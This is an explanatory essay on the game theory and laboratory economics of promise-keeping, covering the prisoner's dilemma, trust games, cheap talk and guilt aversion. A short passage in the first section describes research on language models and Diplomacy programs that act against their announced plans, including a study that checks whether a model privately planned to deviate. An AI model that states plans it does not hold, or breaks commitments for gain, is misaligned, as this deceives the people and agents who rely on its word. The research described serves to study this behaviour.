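# Broken Promises and the Failure of Cooperation Among Self-Interested Agents

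## What counts as a broken commitment, and why does cooperation depend on trust?

A promise is a statement by an agent about what that agent will do. An agent can be a person, a company, a government or a computer program, as long as it makes choices and does better under some outcomes than others. A promise that others are meant to rely on is a commitment. If the agent has no way to act otherwise, the commitment is binding. Most everyday commitments are non-binding. For example, nothing physically stops a borrower who has agreed to repay a loan from keeping the money. Breaking a non-binding commitment can benefit the agent once, but it makes the agent's next promise harder to believe, and sometimes other agents' promises too. Agents who cannot believe each other pass up deals that would have benefited them both.

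Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a precise way to state this problem. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how well the player does. Laboratory experiments usually use money as the payoff, which is convenient but leaves out guilt, pride and any liking a player has for the partner. Predictions that assume players care only about money can therefore fail for real people.

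### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of cooperation failing. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did.

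Researchers usually replace the prison terms with points. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran a famous computer contest that Robert Axelrod organized around the game, using his scoring. To defect is to choose the action that serves oneself at the partner's expense. A player gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's score and the second is the partner's.

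| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So a player who cares only about points will defect without needing to predict the partner's choice. The partner can reason the same way, so both end up with 1 point.

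That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. A player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. The other three cells are not equilibria, because a player can gain by defecting in each of them. From mutual cooperation, either player can move up from 3 to 5, and where only one cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1. Although mutual defection is the only equilibrium, it has the lowest combined payoff in the table, 2 points compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

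If the players talk first and both announce that they will cooperate, the payoffs in the table don't change. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of promise-breaking by language models, defines the temptation to break a promise as the best payoff a player could get if everyone else did as announced, minus the payoff from keeping its own word. When both players have announced cooperation, the temptation is 5 − 3 = 2. If the partner has announced defection, a player who promised to cooperate still gains 1 − 0 = 1 by breaking the promise. Only a player who announced defection has nothing to gain by switching.

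A contract that held both players to cooperation would help these two. Each would sign it, because each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. More trust would not help, since a player who feels certain that the partner will cooperate has, if anything, more to gain from defecting. The dilemma depends on the players being unable to make binding agreements. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who experimented with the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, were interested in games with that condition.

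### What looks like a broken promise

Suppose a carpenter tells a client on Monday that she will start work on Friday. The client takes Friday off to let her in, and nobody comes. There are at least three stories that fit:

- She had already booked another job for Friday when she spoke, and said yes to stop the client from calling a rival.
- She meant to come, but on Wednesday somebody offered her better pay for the same day, and she took it.
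- She meant to come, set out, and her van broke down.

A fourth story ends the same way but involves no promise. The client had lent her a trailer the week before and assumed she would return the favour on Friday, but she found something more profitable to do. She defected, and the client may well resent it, but she had never promised to help.

Only the carpenter with the prior booking deceived anyone. It takes a little work to say why, since a statement about Friday cannot be false on Monday. The legal scholars Ayres and Klass (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, start from the point that breaking a promise and lying are different things. But a promise, they argue, usually also represents that the speaker intends to keep it, and an intention exists at the time of speaking. They quote an English judge, Lord Bowen, who held in 1885 that what somebody intends is "as much a fact as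 the state of his digestion". The double-booked carpenter misstated such a fact. The one who took the better offer, and the one with the broken van, told the truth on Monday about what they then planned. (If the carpenter who changed her plan had two days to telephone and chose not to, the excuse wears thin. She let the client go on relying on something she knew was out of date.)

In *Lying by promising*, the philosopher Marsili (2016) defines the boundary more exactly, arguing that a promise is insincere only if the speaker does not intend to do the thing, believes they will not do it, or both. The belief condition matters for promises that nobody could have kept, because inability clears the speaker of deception only if the speaker did not expect it. A carpenter who knew on Monday that her van would not start made an insincere promise, even if she wanted to come.

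People can also deceive without breaking a promise. Ayres and Klass imagine a developer, Leona, who signs a contract with a landowner, Donald, to either buy his land for $100,000 within a year or pay him $5,000. She has already secretly decided not to buy, and wants the contract only to stop a competitor from building a shopping mall on the land. At the end of the year she pays the $5,000, as agreed. Donald still loses out, because he would have charged more for the contract if he had known she would not buy. A count of broken promises would therefore leave out Leona's deception, even though it would include the carpenter whose van broke down.

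The client can see that the carpenter didn't come, but not whether the carpenter ever meant to. According to the Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie*, a guide for litigators, intent can rarely be proved directly, so courts let a plaintiff infer it from the circumstances, but not from nonperformance alone. The carpenter's diary would be useful evidence because it shows another job written in for Friday before Monday's phone call, but few partners ever get to read such a diary.

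Researchers who study artificial agents also define broken commitments in different ways. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) defines a contract between two game-playing programs as a restriction on the moves each may make next turn. Any move outside the permitted set violates the contract, and a program can make such a move only if the contract is non-binding. Because this definition ignores intentions, it can be applied without guessing at them, but it cannot distinguish a planned betrayal from a late change of plan.

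Shi and colleagues call any gap between announcement and action a "lie", which seems too strong. The experimenters assigned the announcements and the models chose only the actions, so a mismatch cannot show that a model misstated a plan it held. *When Agents Lie*, a later paper from the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates a model's private plan, its public announcement and its final action, which makes it possible to check whether the model had already planned to deviate when it made the announcement. "Deviation" is the right neutral word for acting differently from what one announced or agreed, whatever the reason. Deception about intentions is the narrower case of stating a plan one does not hold so that someone else forms a false belief about what one will do.

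The client loses the Friday whether the carpenter's van broke down or she secretly booked another job, but the reason matters, mostly because it affects whether the client can trust her next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trusting people as relying on them to be both competent and willing to do something. A broken van gives the client reason to doubt the carpenter's competence, or the van's reliability. If she secretly booked another job, the client has reason to doubt her willingness and anything she says about it.

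Trust here means the probability an agent assigns to another agent's cooperating or keeping its word, as shown by the first agent's willingness to rely on the second. Many philosophers think trust involves more than this. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed, so an alarm clock that fails to ring has not betrayed its owner. Others treat trust as a judgment that the risk of relying on someone is low, and critics object that this loses Baier's distinction. The objection seems right about friendship, but the thinner definition is more useful for working out whether someone will accept a deal, because it lets trust be expressed as a number.

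### The trust game

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) describes an economics experiment in which two strangers, A and B, play a game once. A can stay Out, and each player receives $5, or go In and let B decide the next step. If B chooses Don't Roll, B receives $14 and A gets nothing. If B chooses Roll, B receives $10 and the experimenter rolls a six-sided die for A, who gets nothing if it lands on one and $12 otherwise.

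The game models a business partnership. A is an investor deciding whether to hire B, and Roll is the costly effort that B ought to put in once hired. Effort usually makes the project succeed. In some sessions, B could send A a written message before A decided, such as a promise to Roll. Such a message is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send, binds nobody and does not change the payoffs.

The die is there to hide B's choice from A, so an A who ends up with nothing may have been cheated or may have been unlucky. If 100 A's go In and 80 of their partners Roll, about 13 of those rolls will come up one. The other 20 B's don't roll, so about 33 A's get nothing, and about 13 of them, or two in five, had a partner who chose Roll. A B who promised to Roll and did so kept the promise even if the die came up one, but a promise that A would get the $12 could be broken by bad luck.

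Players who care only about money can easily work out what to do by reasoning backward from the last move. B gets $14 for Don't Roll and $10 for Roll, so B does not roll. A can foresee this, compares $0 from In with $5 from Out, and stays Out. Both finish with $5, although In followed by Roll would have given them an average of $10 each.

Not every B cares only about money, however, and A may suspect as much. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's choosing Roll. A roll is worth, on average,

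5/6 × $12 + 1/6 × $0 = $10

to A, and Don't Roll is worth nothing, so going In is worth 10 × *p* dollars. Staying Out is worth $5 for certain. A gains from going In only if 10 × *p* is greater than 5, which means that *p* must be above 0.5.

Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying Out paid each player $7. The same calculation then gives a threshold of 0.7, so a deal needs more trust when the alternative is better. An A who puts the chance of Roll at 0.6 should go In under the first version and stay Out under the second, even though A's opinion of B is the same.

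These thresholds assume that A cares only about the average payoff. An A who dislikes risk will understandably want a higher *p*, since at *p* = 0.5 the chance of leaving with nothing is about 58 percent, including the risk from the die roll.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish player defects no matter how much they trust the other player. In the game between A and B, A has no temptation to cheat and only has to decide whether to rely on B, so A's choice depends on trust. Suppose B would Roll, but A puts the chance at 0.4. A stays Out and each gets $5. If A had gone In, each would have received $10 on average, so A's doubt cost each of them $5, or $3 in the version where staying Out pays $7, even though B did nothing wrong.

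A was not necessarily making a mistake by staying Out, either. In the sessions with the $5 alternative and no messages, 20 of 45 B's (44 percent) chose Roll. That is just under the threshold, so an A who knew the true rate would have done better, on average, to stay Out. Only 9 of the 45 pairs combined In with Roll. The other 11 B's who chose Roll had partners who stayed Out, so their choice did not raise anyone's payoff.

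Those 11 would have liked to tell their partners what they were going to do. They could promise to Roll, but the other B's could write the same words. A promise that persuades A to choose In raises B's payoff from $5 to $10 if B intends to Roll, and from $5 to $14 if B doesn't.

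## When is a costless promise worth believing?

Talk doesn't change the payoffs directly, but it can change what the listener does, and a speaker whose interests are close to the listener's may lose by misleading them. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) therefore disagree both with economists who ask why anybody would tell the truth when talk costs nothing and with those who assume that players who can talk will settle on a good equilibrium.

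### Why listeners can always ignore a message

The first example is about private information rather than promises. A firm, Rayco, has to give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. A high-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the undemanding one, which bores her. A low-ability Sally gets 1 from the undemanding job and nothing from the demanding one. Rayco gets 1 from a well-placed high-ability Sally, 3 from a well-placed low-ability Sally, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally can tell Rayco her ability, and Rayco can believe her, because lying would get her the job that gives her nothing.

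The game also has a second equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores everything Sally says. It gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Since Sally's words don't affect which job she gets, she may as well say things unrelated to her ability. As long as she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and the same reasoning shows that every cheap-talk game has one, even when both sides would gain from honest talk. Here a high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of 2, and Rayco's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5.

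The standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains that these methods compare payoffs, and cheap-talk messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin argue instead that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On that view, Rayco has no good reason to ignore Sally, and babbling is mathematically possible but real people would avoid it.

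### Partial conflict makes talk vague

Sally wanted Rayco to know the truth. Suppose instead that her ability is a number *t* between 0 and 1, and that she wants Rayco to believe it is *t* + *b*, where *b* is a small positive number that both of them know. She wants a slightly inflated rating because higher-rated employees earn more, but she doesn't want to be given work she can't handle. Rayco can no longer trust an exact claim from her, because she would add *b* to her true ability if Rayco took her number at face value, and 2*b* if Rayco subtracted *b* to compensate.

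Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that talk can still carry information in cases like this if it is vague. The speaker divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Suppose *b* = 0.1, every ability is equally likely, and Sally can say either "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. Rayco then estimates her ability at the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If Sally's ability is 0.2, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.3. "Low" misses that by 0.15 and "high" by 0.35, so she tells the truth, because the only exaggeration available is too large. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.4, which is 0.25 from either estimate, so the boundary falls there.

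In general the boundary between two such messages falls at 0.5 − 2*b*. As *b* grows, "low" covers less and less, and at *b* = 0.25 it vanishes and only babbling is left. Smaller conflicts allow finer distinctions: *N* different messages are possible when 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so *b* = 0.02 allows five. Perfectly precise talk requires identical interests. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one; the theorem itself survives.)

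Crawford adds that the speaker can lose too. Sally would sometimes do better if she could bind herself to tell the truth, because Rayco would then believe her.

### Self-signalling and self-committing promises

Sally's ability is already fixed when she speaks, but an intention can change afterwards, partly because of what the speaker has said. Someone who hears a promise must therefore also ask whether the speaker will still intend to keep it. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan tells Roberto "I'm off to Eatery 2". They want to eat together, and each gets 3 if they meet at any of the town's three good restaurants and 0 if they go to different ones.

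If Susan were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want Roberto to believe her promise to go to Eatery 2, because she would eat alone. Her promise is therefore self-signalling, meaning that she wants him to believe it only if she intends to keep it. If she thinks he believes her, she will want to go to Eatery 2, because she will expect to find him there. This makes the promise self-committing, meaning that the speaker wants to keep it if the listener believes it. Because the promise is both self-signalling and self-committing, Roberto can safely rely on it and drive to Eatery 2.

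(It helps if only one of them speaks. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, studied pairs who wanted to coordinate but preferred different meeting points. According to Crawford, 95 percent of pairs coordinated when one player could announce a plan and only 55 percent when both announced at once, since two sincere announcements can conflict.)

A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. Speakers who plan to defect also gain from a cooperating partner, so they want to be believed just as cooperators do. Being trusted gives the speaker no reason to cooperate, since defecting still has a higher payoff. A selfish listener would also defect, even if certain the promise was true.

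The hard case lies in between. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits, and catching a stag takes both of them. Each cell gives Artemis's payoff first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are Nash equilibria. The first pays more but is riskier. If *q* is the probability that Calliope hunts stag, Artemis expects 9*q* from stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + *q* from rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *q* is above 7/8. If Artemis promises to hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she expects 9 from keeping her word and 8 from breaking it, so the promise is self-committing.

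### Aumann's objection and the reply

Robert Aumann used this game in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) to argue that the promise is worthless all the same. His argument runs as follows:

1. Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she herself plans to do. If Artemis hunts stag, Calliope's company raises her payoff from 0 to 9. If she hunts rabbits, having no competition raises it from 7 to 8.
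2. So if the promise has any chance of persuading Calliope, Artemis will make it whether or not she means it.
3. Calliope can work this out. Hearing the promise, she learns that Artemis would like her to hunt stag, which she already knew from the payoffs.
4. Her estimate of *q* stays where it was. If she was going to hunt rabbits before the conversation, she still will.

In Aumann's stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a player who expects to be believed will want to keep it. But it is not self-signalling, because even a player who plans to hunt hare gains from being believed. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

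Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a lot in bringing about the stag hunt. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of events matters. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits when she speaks, Aumann is right about her. But if she speaks before deciding, she will consider whether Calliope believed her, and if she thinks so, her best choice is to hunt the stag.

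If Artemis promises to hunt stag and is sure that Calliope will hunt it too, she loses a point by hunting rabbits instead, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains by exploiting the other player's trust. Artemis breaks her promise only if she thinks the chance that Calliope will hunt stag is below 7/8. Whether the promise succeeds therefore depends on whether the hunters expect it to. Success and failure are both consistent with selfish, rational play, and logic alone doesn't determine which occurs.

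A costless promise might be worth believing if people have even a very slight preference for honesty. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, assume that people reason only a few steps ahead about each other and tell the truth whenever a lie would gain them nothing. The simplest player in their model picks an action at random and announces it truthfully. Someone who expects to meet such a player believes announcements and responds to them. Someone who expects to meet a believer announces stag and hunts it, because the partner will then hunt stag too. Two hunters who both reason at least that far get 9 each.

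### Laboratory tests

Russell Cooper and three co-authors had people play a similar game in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). A safe action paid 800 points whatever the partner did, and a risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome without messages, but 53 percent did when one player made an announcement and 90 percent did when both made one. Crawford interprets the messages as reassurance, since each player already wanted the better outcome and needed only to hear that the other was willing to risk it. Unlike in Aumann's game, a player who plans to take the safe 800 doesn't care what the partner does, and so has no motive to lie.

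In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) compared Cooper's game with a version in which they changed two payoffs. In the altered game, the safe action paid 700 if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner took the risk, so even a player who planned to play safe had a reason to announce the risky action. They ran both games at the University of Manchester, with announcements from both players and a new partner in each of ten rounds. Players announced the risky action about equally often in the two games. When both had announced it, both followed through 137 times out of 148 (93 percent) in Cooper's game and 32 times out of 130 (25 percent) in the altered game.

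That strongly supports Aumann's argument. Messages even did some harm in the altered game, raising the share of mismatched pairs, in which one player took the risk alone, from 27 to 47 percent. But they also raised the share of pairs who reached the good outcome from 5.5 to 18.5 percent, whereas Aumann's argument implies that they should have no effect.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a very different result in Barcelona with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. One player in each pair marked a slip that read "I intend to play" A or B, and both then chose their actions. Of 90 senders, 89 announced stag. Both players then chose stag in 77 of the 90 pairs (86 percent), compared with 17 percent in sessions without messages. By Charness's counts, 79 of the 89 senders who announced stag kept their word (88.8 percent). The threshold for believing them was 87.5 percent, so the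 receivers who trusted the message were narrowly right to do so.

| Experiment | Would a player who plays safe still want the partner to take the risk? | Who sent messages | Good outcome without messages | Good outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Communication in coordination games* | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| *Communication in coordination games* | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
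| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's payoffs | Yes | One player | 17% | 86% |

Charness also tried the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona, with a written message from one player, and 84 percent of pairs reached the good outcome, so the payoffs don't explain the gap between the two cities. The remaining possible explanations are the number of players communicating, the use of paper instead of a computer, and differences between the two groups of students. Charness could not say which of these mattered. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of this literature, Agranov finds that one-way announcements work very well in stag hunts with symmetric payoffs, whereas two-way announcements give less consistent results.

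In one of two further sessions of Charness's experiment, senders had to choose their action before filling in the slip, and receivers knew this. As Farrell had put it, the announcement was then exactly Aumann's case. 82 percent of senders still announced stag, but only 57 percent of those had chosen it. Both players hunted stag in 38 percent of pairs, compared with 88 percent in the same game when senders announced before choosing. The groups varied a lot, with two hunting stag almost throughout and two collapsing to rabbits. People evidently care about the order, although a purely rational player has no obvious reason to, since the receiver can't see the sender's choice either way. Perhaps they care because a sender who has already chosen is plainly either reporting the choice or lying about it.

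The other session used a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had marked on the slip. They didn't, since 71 of the 90 senders announced cooperation but only 7 of those 71 cooperated, as did 6 of the 71 receivers who got that message. The same kind of slip worked in the stag hunt but failed in the dilemma, so whether a promise is self-committing seems to matter a great deal, and whether it is self-signalling matters less than Aumann thought.

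But people don't necessarily read messages only as the theory recommends. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström had people send messages in eight games and found that senders used them both to coordinate and to deceive. The messages changed what receivers believed even in games where selfish reasoning alone would determine the outcome.

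### When everyone makes the same promise

In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, call a B reliable if that B would choose Roll, and suppose for the moment that sending a message has no effect on B's choice. Let *h* be the share of B's who are reliable, *a* the share of reliable B's who promise to Roll, and *u* the share of unreliable B's who make the same promise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a B who promises is reliable:

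P(reliable | promise) = *h* × *a* / [*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *u*]

The top of the fraction covers promises from reliable B's, and the bottom covers all promises. If *a* and *u* are equal, they cancel and the fraction equals *h*, which is what A believed before reading anything. A promise is evidence of reliability only to the extent that reliable people make it more often than unreliable ones.

Let *h* be 0.44, the rate of Roll choices in the $5 version without messages. If every reliable B promises, A's trust depends on how many unreliable Bs also promise.

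| Share of unreliable B's who promise | Chance that a B who promises is reliable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 100% | 44% |

When A's threshold is 50 percent, promises work until about 79 percent of the unreliable B's make them, and beyond that A stays Out. In the $7 version, where the threshold is 70 percent, promises stop working once about a third of the unreliable B's make them.

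Unreliable B's have a reason to promise too, since they gain even more than reliable ones when A believes them. If every reliable B promises, staying silent would also reveal that a B is unreliable. So all of them promise, which economists call pooling, and A learns nothing about which B's are reliable. Because the unreliable B's lie, each reliable B gets $5 instead of the $10 they would have earned if A could have recognized them.

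The liars gain nothing by lying. Once A ignores all promises, an unreliable B also gets $5, the same as if nobody had lied and A had turned the unreliable ones away. The same thing happens in Farrell and Rabin's second version of the Sally story. A low-ability Sally would get 2 from the demanding job and only 1 from the undemanding one, so both kinds of Sally claim high ability. Rayco disregards the claim and assigns the undemanding job. The low-ability Sally gets 1, which is what she would have got by being honest, while the high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of 2. No individual liar can fix this by being honest. To separate themselves, the reliable would need to do something the unreliable would not copy, such as putting down a deposit that they would lose by not delivering.

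### A cost of breaking one's word

That calculation assumed that B's message had no effect on B's choice. But promising can change the choice if breaking a promise feels bad. Once A has trusted B, B gains $14 − $10 = $4 by not rolling. If B would rather lose $4 than break a promise, B will Roll after promising to, even if B wouldn't have done so otherwise.

Suppose that out of 100 B's, 44 would Roll in any case, another 20 would Roll only to keep a promise, and all 100 promise to Roll. The promise doesn't help A tell them apart, but 64 will now Roll, which is enough for A to go In when staying Out pays $5, though not when it pays $7. So a promise can be worth believing even though everyone makes it, as long as making it changes what enough people do. The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where a player gains at most 2 by defecting. If both players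 have promised to cooperate and each would suffer a loss of more than 2 for breaking that promise, cooperating becomes the better choice for both.

Many promises can be half kept. Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, model two partners in a joint project, such as co-authors who tell each other how much work they will put in. Each promises a level of effort *s* between 0 and 1, and then chooses an actual effort *x*. If the partner's effort is *y*, a player's utility is

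*xy* − *cx*²/2 − (*λ*/2)(*s* − *x*)²

The first term is the player's return from the project, which is larger when both work hard. The second is the cost of effort, where *c* lies between 1 and 2. The third is the psychological cost of reneging. It grows with the square of the gap between promise and act, so a small shortfall hurts very little and a large one hurts a lot. The number *λ* measures how much the player minds. Given the partner's effort, the best choice is

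*x* = (*y* + *λs*) / (*c* + *λ*)

When *λ* = 0, the promise drops out of the equation and *x* = *y*/*c*. If *c* is 1.1, each player wants to put in about 9 percent less effort than the partner. No positive level of effort is stable, because each would keep cutting below the other until both did nothing. Full effort from both would have earned them 0.45 each.

If both players have *λ* = 0.5 and promise full effort, solving the two equations together gives each an effort of *λ*/(*λ* + *c* − 1) = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. This is less than they promised but far more than they would have done without the promise. Each works harder partly because the other does, and in this sense the promise is partly self-enforcing.

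Heller and Sturrock find that partners make such promises only if both mind breaking their word, but not too much. If they hardly mind, promises don't affect effort, so neither partner makes a serious one. If they mind a great deal, a promise is nearly binding, and the undercutting moves to the promising stage, where each tries to promise a bit less than the other until both promise nothing. In between, a promise is firm enough for the other partner to take seriously, and that partner is flexible enough to respond by working harder. For two equally scrupulous partners with *c* = 1.1, the equations put this middle range at *λ* between roughly 0.03 and 7.8. The range narrows as effort becomes more costly, and at *c* = 1.25 it disappears.

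Heller and Sturrock also argue that if people imitate whoever does well, a population tends to settle on a moderate dislike of reneging. However, they assume throughout that each partner can see the other's *λ*. A stranger in the trust game can't, and someone with no scruples can promise as warmly as anyone else.

Charness's prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how little people can mind breaking a promise. A sender who expected the partner to defect gained 60 pesetas, about 40 US cents, by defecting too, and one who expected cooperation gained half that. Of the 71 senders who had announced that they would cooperate, 64 defected. But they had made the announcement by marking a letter on a printed slip, and people may mind more about breaking a promise they have put into their own words.

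## Do people keep promises they could profit from breaking?

Most players in Charness's prisoner's dilemma broke a promise they had made by marking a slip. In the trust game, Charness and Dufwenberg gave each B a blank sheet of paper, and 48 of 91 B's used it to promise, in their own words, to Roll. Of those 48, 38 (79 percent) kept their promise, although a B whose partner went In could make $4 more by not rolling.

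Many people keep promises they could profit from breaking, at least when the profit is a few dollars. It is harder to say how many do so because they promised, since some would have cooperated anyway. Economists also disagree about why a promise should matter to someone who will never meet their partner again.

### What changed when B could write to A

Charness and Dufwenberg ran two versions of the game, one where staying Out pays each player $5 and one where it pays $7, each with and without messages. Each B chose before learning whether A had gone In, so the figures include every B.

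| Sessions | A went In | B chose Roll | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out pays $5, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Out pays $5, B writes to A | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Out pays $5, A writes to B | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| Out pays $7, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| Out pays $7, B writes to A | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B raised both trust and trustworthiness by roughly 20 percentage points in each version. Messages from A had no clear effect on how often B rolled, which suggests that B's own words matter more than hearing from A.

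In the $5 version, messages raised the share of Bs who chose Roll well above the 50 percent at which A breaks even, so going In was worth $6.67 on average. In the $7 version, A breaks even at 70 percent, but messages raised the share only to 49 percent. An A who trusted every B in those sessions would have earned about $2 less on average by going In than by staying out.

An A could earn more by using B's message to decide whether to go In. In the $7 version, 20 of the 24 B's who promised to Roll did so (83 percent), compared with 4 of the 25 who made no promise (16 percent). Going In was therefore worth an average of $8.33 to A after a promise and $1.60 without one. A's mostly chose accordingly, with 67 percent going In after a promise and 28 percent without one. The gap in B's behavior was smaller in the $5 version, where 75 percent Rolled after promising to and 56 percent Rolled without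 a promise.

Across both versions, 79 percent of B's who promised rolled, compared with 33 percent of the others. This difference can't show that promising makes people roll, because B's chose whether to promise, and those who already meant to roll had more reason to say so. The $7 version offers a hint of this, since B's who could write but didn't promise rolled less often (16 percent) than B's who had no chance to write (25 percent). But such sorting can't change how many B's roll in total, and the total nearly doubled when B's could write to A, so being able to write must have changed what some of them did.

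### Guilt or commitment?

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion, the idea that people feel bad about giving others less than they were expecting. Let *τ* be the probability that B thinks A assigns to Roll. B then thinks that A expects 10*τ* dollars from going In. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, so B has let A down by 10*τ* dollars. The theory makes guilt proportional to that amount, with a number *γ* for how much a particular B minds:

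B's utility from Don't Roll = 14 − *γ* × 10*τ*

Rolling gives B 10, so B rolls if *γτ* is above 0.4.

If B's *γ* is 0.7, disappointing A by a dollar feels to B like losing 70 cents. In the $5 version without messages, B's guessed on average that A's who trusted them expected a 46 percent chance of Roll. With that belief, this B's guilt from not rolling is $3.22, less than the $4 gained. When B's could send messages, their average guess was 64 percent, which raises the guilt to $4.48, so the same B rolls. In this theory, a promise works only by changing what A expects and what B believes about those expectations. Charness and Dufwenberg give poker as an example of talk that causes no guilt, since nobody expects the truth.

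The rival explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anybody expects. Heller and Sturrock's model represents this dislike as a cost of reneging. The two explanations differ when A plainly doesn't believe B's promise to Roll. A guilt-averse B can then break the promise with a fairly clear conscience, because A expected very little, but a B who cares about keeping promises still feels bound.

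Charness and Dufwenberg asked B's to guess what A's expected, and paid them for good guesses. In all five sets of sessions, the B's who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't, as guilt aversion predicts. In the $5 version with messages from B, the averages were 73 and 45 percent. But Vanberg (2008) points out in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* that the decision to roll could instead cause the higher guess, since somebody who rolls out of generosity, or to keep a promise, may well assume that A expected it. A promise also commits B at the same time as it raises A's expectations, so comparing games with and without promises cannot show whether the commitment or the expectations led B to roll.

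### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg separated them by giving some people a new partner after they had made their promises. The experiment involved 192 students in Jena, Germany, and each round went as follows:

1. Two students exchange short messages by computer. Neither knows yet which of them will get to choose, and most promise to Roll if they do.
2. The computer picks one of them to choose between Roll and Don't Roll, with the same payoffs as in the trust game but in euros. The other is a recipient with no decision to make.
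3. In half of the pairs, the computer replaces the recipient with one from another pair. The chooser learns about the switch and can read what somebody else promised the new recipient. Recipients don't learn whether a switch has happened.
4. The chooser decides.

Recipients don't know whether the chooser they face is the person who made them a promise, so they expect the same either way, and choosers know this. If guilt aversion explains promise-keeping, choosers should Roll as often for a stranger who received a promise from someone else as for their own partner, but if people care about keeping their own word, they should Roll more often for their own partner.

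Choosers who had made a promise rolled 73 percent of the time for their own partner and 54 percent of the time for a stranger who had received the same promise from somebody else, although they thought both recipients expected about the same. They rolled 52 percent of the time for a stranger who had received no promise. Other people's promises therefore made almost no difference, even though choosers realized that those promises had raised the stranger's hopes.

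This comparison is better evidence than the one between promisers and non-promisers, because everyone in it had promised and the computer decided at random who got a new partner. About half of the promisers rolled regardless of who their partner was, and roughly one in five seems to have rolled only because the promise was their own. Chatting alone does not explain this, because choosers who had chatted without promising rolled 52 percent of the time for their own partner, no more often than for a stranger.

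But in Vanberg's game, unlike the original, the recipient doesn't decide whether to trust anyone, and both players can make promises. In *Promises and Partner-Switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) added the switch to the original trust game, where only B writes and A then chooses In or Out. They tested 226 students in Rome. The table shows how often people who had made a promise chose Roll in each experiment.

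| | For their own partner | For a stranger with someone else's promise | For a stranger with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg, Jena | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Rome | 74% | 70% | 59% |

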